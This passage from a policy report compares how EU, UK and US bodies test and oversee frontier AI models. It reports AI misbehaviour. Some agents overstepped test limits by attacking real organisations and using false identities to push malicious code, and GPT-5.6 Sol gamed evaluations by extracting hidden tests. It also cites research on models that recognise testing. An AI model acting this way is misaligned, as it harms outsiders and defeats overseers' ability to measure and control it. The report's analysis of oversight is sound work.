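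OpenAI already had duties under the Act, but the Office couldn't yet enforce them. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that Europe had learned of the attack from a corporate blog. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had accessed three organisations' systems without permission during the company's security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given the model real internet access, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

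The Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the Office. Chinese companies received some of the August requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

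Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, nobody has to answer a simple request. But Mondaq describes requests to model developers under Article 91 as legally binding. Virkkunen later said all the companies had replied.

The Commission later asked Anthropic and OpenAI more specific questions about the attacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say it contacted both companies in October. On 6 November, almost four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Office sent them further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed.

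Virkkunen's explanation, reported by ECO, is probably the best evidence of how well the system was working. She said the companies had sent incident reports, as the law required, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A larger office could have followed up sooner, but it couldn't have obtained reports of incidents that the developers had missed.

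The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent information requests and was assessing the answers. By then the Commission had announced no evaluation under Article 92, no corrective measure under Article 93 and no fine.

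Four months without a penalty isn't unusual for the Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic around the turn of the year would roughly match that pace, but a new model can appear and spread across the internet in far less time.

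Any case would also depend on whether the Act covers the attacks, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the companies were running tests when their agents escaped. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption prevailed, the Office would have little authority over some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, when developers test its strongest abilities without the usual safeguards.

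### How much work the Code of Practice can shift

The Commission responds to complaints about staffing by saying that developers carry out most of the assessment themselves. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate compliance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta was the most prominent developer to refuse.

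A company that signs the safety chapter sets its own risk limits, tests its model against them and explains in a report why the remaining risk is acceptable. It also brings in outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and reports serious incidents. The Office should receive the report on the model by release, though it can let a cooperative developer send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. Even a developer that follows the Code may therefore give officials no time to check its work before release.

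The Code makes a small office more effective. Thirty-six people could read the reports and investigate the few that look weak, though they could not repeat every test on every large model. The Commission has also said it will trust companies that sign the Code more, and will send more information requests to those that don't, so the Office can concentrate its effort.

A developer's report covers only what the developer thought to test. In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This capacity would be more useful than a larger headcount alone. Officials can check a compute estimate from records, but to check a claim that a model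 can't build a cyberattack, they have to try to make it build one.

On the evidence so far, the Code helps the Office supervise a small number of cooperative companies with closed models. It helps much less with a developer that hasn't signed, or with an open model below the compute line whose developer has never contacted the Office. In those cases the Office has to do its own testing with few staff.

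### When the weights come from abroad

The Act covers developers outside the EU that supply models to the European market in the course of business, even if they charge nothing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. The Next Web described it as a 2.8-trillion-parameter model billed as the world's largest open-weight system. Developers ranked it above GPT-5.6 Sol on a blind coding leaderboard. That ranking would be a good reason for the Office or its panel to examine the model more closely, though one leaderboard doesn't prove high-impact capabilities.

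The Office could test the published weights without Moonshot's help. If the model belonged in the systemic-risk category, Moonshot would lose any open-source exemption and need a representative in the EU. The Office could then demand Moonshot's risk assessments and, in a serious case, require the company to withdraw the model.

Withdrawal would have a limited effect, because Moonshot could only remove its own download page and stop serving European customers. A fine would work best against a company with revenue or assets in Europe. A developer with neither could ignore the Office, and European officials would then have to enforce the rules against the businesses using the model, most of which national authorities oversee.

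Modified copies are even harder to control. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removed them and republished the weights would usually have none of the original developer's duties under the Act.

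## The United Kingdom: a state evaluator without legal powers

Britain's arrangement is roughly the reverse of the European one. By its own account, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is the world's largest government team working on the risks of advanced AI, and it has tested many leading models before release. But no British law requires a developer to hand over a model, and AISI can't stop anyone from publishing one.

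### Staff, money and pay

Rishi Sunak's government created the institute in 2023 with £100 million. Transformer reported that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. By July 2026, it had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). Its technical staff alone outnumbered the European evaluation unit nearly three to one. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express, put the institute's staff at about 100 in May 2026, but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

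The profile put total government backing at £360 million. The only annual figure, a budget of about £66 million, comes from the Greek news site Reporter.gr. That fits Transformer's estimate that AISI has almost six times as much money as its American counterpart.

AISI can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and, unlike the European AI Office, hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had freed it from much of Westminster's bureaucracy. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI and also advises the prime minister, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025.

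### Models by agreement

AISI now gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the main developers. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that some developers had not given the institute the early access they had promised at a summit in November 2023, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name those developers.

By 2026 access was much better. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed that the UK was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*).

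Developers also let AISI switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests, so that its staff can measure what a model can do without them. Other AISI staff test whether the filters can be bypassed. One team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of a new version of ChatGPT. The team shares such findings with the companies so that they can fix the weaknesses.

### One evaluation, from start to finish

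"The Last Ones" is AISI's simulation of an attack on a company's network. A model must explore the network, break into machines, steal passwords and move from one computer to another until it can steal data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them all.

The model works as an agent, meaning that software lets it repeatedly run a command, read the result and decide what to do next. It has the tools in Kali Linux, a standard kit for security testers. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from these tests, the software also condenses the record of earlier work so that a long attempt can continue. Each attempt, or run, can use up to 100 million tokens.

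AISI records how many steps the model completes and whether it reaches the end. Counting steps makes the test more informative because, when two models both fail, one may still have got much further than the other.

| Model | Runs at the full budget | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 16 of 32 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10 | 22 of 32 | 3 |

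These results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published six days after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. A version saved later in the model's development finished in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks without human help, once it had been given access. It would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no defenders and lacked much of the usual security software. The test also did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company.

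The government responded with an open letter to business leaders about AI cyber threats. It included AISI's assessment that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The finding had no legal effect on Anthropic, because British law sets no threshold for AI models.

### What ten runs can establish

Suppose Parliament did set a threshold, and extra duties applied to any model that would complete this attack in at least half of its attempts. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs, so its observed success rate was 30%. The standard error, a measure of how much such a rate varies by chance, is:

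√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.145

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 30% gives a rough 95% confidence interval of 2% to 58%. This shortcut works poorly with so few runs. Wilson's method works better and gives about 11% to 60%. Both intervals include 50%, so an official can't tell from the test which side of the line the model is on.

The newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 give a Wilson interval of about 31% to 83%, which also includes 50% and overlaps the older checkpoint's interval. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap this large would appear by chance in more than a third of comparisons. The newer one may well be better, but these counts alone are weak evidence that it is.

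A score of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't carry out the attack. A model that would succeed in one attempt in five has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. An official who exempted it after ten failures would be exempting a model that can complete the whole attack for someone who keeps trying.

AISI would need around 80 runs to narrow the interval to about ten percentage points either side of 30%, and those runs could use 8 billion tokens. This estimate is for one model on one test, and it assumes that the runs are independent and that AISI has set up the test well.

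### Budgets, tools and models that recognise a test

The same model can fall on either side of a line depending on the token budget used to test it. AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and it expects that Mythos Preview would do better with a larger budget. AISI's results are therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, the tester has to choose one, and a developer who wanted an exemption would have a reason to choose a small one.

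The same goes for tools and instructions. Testers can't prove that nobody will ever get more out of the model, however much elicitation they do. This is a bigger problem for open-weight models, since users can keep improving the tools and the weights for years after the test.

A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Mythos Preview didn't finish AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. AISI warned that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office systems that came first. The newer checkpoint completed both simulations.

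Once the best models can finish a test, it no longer distinguishes between them, and testers call it saturated. AISI plans to build harder networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack. If a law based its threshold on scores from "The Last Ones", officials would have to convert that threshold to the new test and retest older models on it. They would have to repeat this whenever the best models saturated a test.

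Models may also recognise when they are being tested. A score is a guide to a model's behaviour outside the test only if the model makes about the same effort in both settings, and testers can't easily check that. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes AISI research on models that cheat, for instance by breaking a rule of the task. The research found that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

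### Three estimates for one model

The clearest example comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

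In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests that METR would use to mark its work. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

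| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. It is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. The estimate in the last row is far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

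If a law had set the line at 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's standard method and above it if cheating counted as success. Somebody who wants to know whether a model can do honest software work should count cheating as failure. But a regulator worried about hacking might reasonably conclude that a model that breaks into the marking system has shown the ability the law is about.

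METR still judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That may be the best inference available, but a government deciding whether the model crossed a line would have been relying partly on OpenAI's own figures.

### The incident of July 2026

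Testing a model at full strength can also put outsiders at risk. In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber exercise, using seven models and two simulated networks. In 10 attempts, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

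AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of their test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both steps were common practice in such tests and served to show what a model could really do. In a number of runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the exercise. But some agents went outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

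The activity began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the runs live for this kind of behaviour, and AISI's security team noticed it only on the morning of the 28th, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving the system. Within an hour of noticing, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

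It has since promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also plans an outside review by METR. A government that wants its own evaluator therefore has to pay for network engineers and people to monitor the tests, as well as researchers who can draw out a model's abilities. Tighter controls may also make a test less realistic, so its results could understate what the model would do for an attacker with an open internet connection.

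The incident also complicated the measurements. One agent left behind accounts and other material that agents in later runs found and used. Calculations like the one for 3 successes in 10 assume that each run starts afresh, but some of these runs did not. AISI couldn't say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional exercise. If AISI's specialists can't settle that with full records of the runs, an ordinary regulator would have little chance of doing so.

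### What AISI cannot do

AISI can't compel a developer to provide a model, and it doesn't approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. If its testers found something alarming just before a release, they could only tell the developer and warn ministers.

AISI's freedom to publish presumably depends on its agreement with each developer, since no statute gives it a right to disclose what a company shares in confidence. Such agreements can be restrictive. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. AISI has more standing than a nonprofit, and it published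 a detailed account of its own embarrassing incident. Publishing against a developer's wishes would still be risky, because the developer decides whether to give AISI its next model.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard, *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had that model. AISI had, however, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

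After several weeks of talks with Washington and the companies, Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said that anyone who depends on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any outcome will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

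### The missing bill

The government has had several chances to give AISI legal powers. When asked in July 2025 whether it would, a minister said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software, which has an identifiable user and an existing regulator, but it does little about a general-purpose model before anyone has started using it.

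In September 2026 Britain still had no comprehensive AI law and no government bill on frontier models. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill that month, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a private member's bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence, but such bills rarely pass and this one lacked government support. The bill defines superintelligence by the ability to seriously damage national security by neutralising or evading the authorities. The ban would have been hard to apply, because someone would have had to recognise that ability in a model before it did any damage.

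On 12 October Narayan also promised to consider stronger protections, including ways to report serious AI incidents, through a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans created no new regulatory powers, set no timetable and placed no obligations on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

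The most detailed proposal came in November from the Commons committee that covers business and science. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the ten weaknesses the committee found in British safeguards. These include the lack of defined risk thresholds, statutory access to models, and adequate protection against irreversible releases. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator able to require independent checks, pause risky training, and delay or prohibit a release.

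At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed international safeguards that include independent assessment of AI companies, and offered AISI's help with the assessment. He wants world leaders to agree on the safeguards at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that he also set up, and will chair, a cabinet committee on AI.

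### Does the lack of powers help?

Defenders of the voluntary arrangement say developers give AISI their models because they don't see it as a regulator. A company that hands over an unfinished model with its filters off gets free expert testing and a list of weaknesses to fix. If the testers could block the release, the company's lawyers would probably want to control every exchange. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes De Zoete crediting the institute's access to its "trusted relationships" with developers.

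The events of April 2026 seem to support this, because AISI got access to Mythos while the EU AI Office struggled to. But the Office couldn't yet enforce its powers over model developers, so the comparison is mostly between two bodies that had to ask for access. AISI's longer record of useful testing or its larger testing staff could explain the difference.

The argument that voluntary status attracts staff is even weaker. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, suggested to Transformer that many AISI employees can concentrate on advanced models because they don't have a law to administer. That may appeal to researchers, but AISI's other advantages are higher pay, open recruitment and freedom from ordinary civil service procedure, and Parliament could give all of these to a body with legal powers.

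AISI can test a model only while its developer consents, and a third party can interrupt that access, as happened in September. A British law requiring companies to provide any model they wanted to sell in Britain for testing would have strengthened AISI's position, but it might not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was offering the model only to American organisations, so a rule tied to the British market might not have applied. A company facing conflicting demands from London and Washington could also have kept its model out of Britain. Britain's dependence on foreign developers limits what either voluntary access or legal powers can achieve.

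Accountability is also a problem. At a *Business and Trade Committee meeting* in September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to his committee's request for a meeting. A statute could set out what the institute must report to Parliament and when.

The Commons committee proposes keeping AISI as the technical adviser and giving legal powers to a separate regulator, with ministers deciding how much risk to accept. This would put some distance between the testers and enforcement. But developers might still share less voluntarily, because they would know that the regulator needed AISI's evidence to justify blocking a model. The regulator would therefore need its own right of access, as the committee recommends.

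That right would matter most for open-weight models. Britain has no capability threshold, so it has no open-source exemption. AISI can test open-weight models after release, and it already tracks how far they trail closed ones. To test them before release, it needs the developer's cooperation. The access Narayan described covers the major Western companies but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, so AISI would probably get their next models only when they are released publicly.

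## The United States testing centre: voluntary access on a small budget

Most leading closed models come from American companies, so the US government is better placed than Britain to get early access to them. But its testing centre, like Britain's AISI, depends on developers' consent, and it has far less money than AISI.

### Three names in three years

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the institute's original job as assessing risks, publishing safety benchmarks and running a consortium on responsible development.

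In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the testing centre a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign models for hidden backdoors and oppose foreign regulation that burdened American technology. These tasks did not include setting a capability threshold or deciding whether a company could release a model. CAISI kept testing models, although many people had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

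CAISI got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order of September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the order gives the new term the same meaning as the old one. The centre's job has hardly changed. NIST tells job applicants that the seventeen tasks assigned under President Trump's AI Action Plan still apply.

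### What developers hand over

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, and later that month the Commerce Department removed the section about their agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

As with AISI, developers often provide the centre with versions of their models that have reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, although the centre's 2025 task list puts it in charge of only unclassified evaluations. Under a June 2026 executive order, other agencies run the classified cyber tests.

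In its announcement, NIST promises the centre access to models but doesn't specify whether the centre will ever hold their weights. Some tests require the weights, and a government that hosts them has to protect them from foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* warns that hosting weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft unless the centre had a highly secure computing facility.

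By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, so developers have evidently cooperated many times. But the total includes tests after release, and several evaluations may be of the same model. A quick check may also count the same as a month of work. The total doesn't show how often a developer fixed or delayed a model because of the results.

There is little published evidence of such effects. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems and reported them privately.

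### DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested without an agreement

The centre needs no agreement to test an open-weight model. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented cloud chips and published the results on 1 May in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026).

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It committed to the set in advance so that it couldn't pick tests to suit a conclusion. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that V4 had been trained on the questions. CAISI built one of these, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite software tools in a different programming language.

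The testers used DeepSeek's recommended settings. They first reproduced the company's own score on a science benchmark, to make sure that they had set the model up correctly. These are six of the nine results, with the overall scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
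| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in mathematics but much lower in hacking. If a law exempted open models weaker than Opus 4.6, V4 would qualify on the hacking test but not the mathematics test.

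To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above V4, so its odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

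CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put it level with models only two months old. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to pick flattering tests, while a developer hoping for an exemption would have a reason to pick hard ones. A government with its own testers doesn't have to accept the developer's selection.

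The eight-month figure is also an estimate of what NTIA called the policymaking runway, the time before open models match the best closed ones. It is an average over five fields, and the time for hacking alone could be longer or shorter. CAISI limited the length of each attempt and tested V4 as DeepSeek had published it, so its scores, like AISI's, are closer to a minimum than a maximum. Because V4's weights were already public, the result could guide a decision about the next open model but not about V4.

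### A verdict on Kimi K3 before its weights were due

The centre came closer to an early verdict in July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by the 27th. CAISI and AISI jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on the 23rd, four days before the deadline. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests.

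In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking until then, averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. On ExploitBench, the test that OpenAI also used on GPT-6 Astra, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to run its own code on the target, but it never succeeded. The best models did so in about half of the 41 tasks.

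On these results, two plausible exemptions would have treated K3 differently. An exemption for open models below the frontier would have covered it, because it was well below the best closed models. An exemption only for models no stronger than the best published open model probably would not have, because K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests. The results were preliminary, and a developer could have disputed such a small set. Neither agency could have stopped Moonshot in any case.

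Other evidence made K3 look much closer to the frontier. It ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena, a leaderboard for chatbots, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the eight-month gap might have collapsed. The eight-month estimate and the Arena ranking may both be right, because a model can be excellent at answering ordinary questions and still be months behind at hacking.

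### Budget, staff and directors

The centre received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer puts it closer to a sixth, probably because it also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years.

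Staff numbers are harder to establish. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many people as CAISI. If AISI still had the roughly 250 staff it had a year earlier, CAISI had at most about 80. CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models. But the centre hires only US citizens and expects them to work in person in Washington or San Francisco. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told Congress that testing experts could easily earn more at a company. He wants to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty".

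The centre stretches its budget by working with private companies. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the capacity to build the test. Such partnerships are a sensible way to get more tests, but the government still needs people who can judge their quality.

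The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, and a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by November.

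### The halt to public reports

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Members of both parties objected. Republican Senator Ted Budd argued in a letter, published in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that public findings helped researchers and kept American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

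The halt wasn't complete, because the Kimi K3 assessment came out three weeks later, but that assessment covered only hacking. CAISI's earlier study of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had also measured political censorship and counted downloads. NIST reported that the model was highly censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In August, Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick why the centre no longer published such findings on Chinese models. AP reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

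A threshold would make this silence a bigger problem. Anyone can check which tests CAISI ran on DeepSeek V4 and how it combined the scores. But if the centre classified a model in secret, outside experts couldn't tell a careful decision from a careless or political one.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told AP about a looser arrangement, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House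 office.

Critics told AP that the White House might politicise the centre's judgements, or alter or soften its findings to please technology companies. Others thought that working closer to the president would give staff more influence and perhaps more money.

The case for influence has some force, because CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's decision to block Mythos and Fable. Officials who work near the people making such decisions could at least explain the results to them before they decide. The promise of money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget and Kratsios had already told Congress in July that the centre could use more.

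The centre also had less independence to lose than the critics imply. It was still formally part of Commerce when the White House removed Burns and officials halted the reports. But moving the centre's leaders would make matters worse for a developer that disputed a classification. Anthropic, for instance, would have good reason to doubt a verdict from the White House that had removed Burns, one of its former researchers.

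### What a larger centre would cost

No statute currently establishes the centre or sets its duties, so a law could give it some protection. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, which would establish the centre in law and provide $20 million a year. This appears to be the bill that Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would also require a study of moving the centre out of NIST. House rules kept the committee from going above $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year.

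Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise that amount. It would move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws, and by July opposition from most Democrats had left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress.

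The Federation of American Scientists' memo has the most detailed budget. It proposes a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Setup and the first year would therefore cost 22 to 43 times the centre's current annual appropriation. The plan includes a secure computing cluster, which could be as small as 128 to 512 advanced chips but would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. The centre's director would advise the president directly on AI risks.

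According to the memo, reaching full capacity would take at least 18 months, so a centre approved at the end of 2026 would not be complete before mid-2028. The memo leaves open whether the centre should be able to demand access to a model. It recommends that the White House study existing powers, such as the Defense Production Act, and tell Congress what further powers are needed. Without such a power, even a centre with 150 testers could examine an unreleased closed model only if the developer agreed.

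## Executive Order 14409: a classified threshold that leaves out open models

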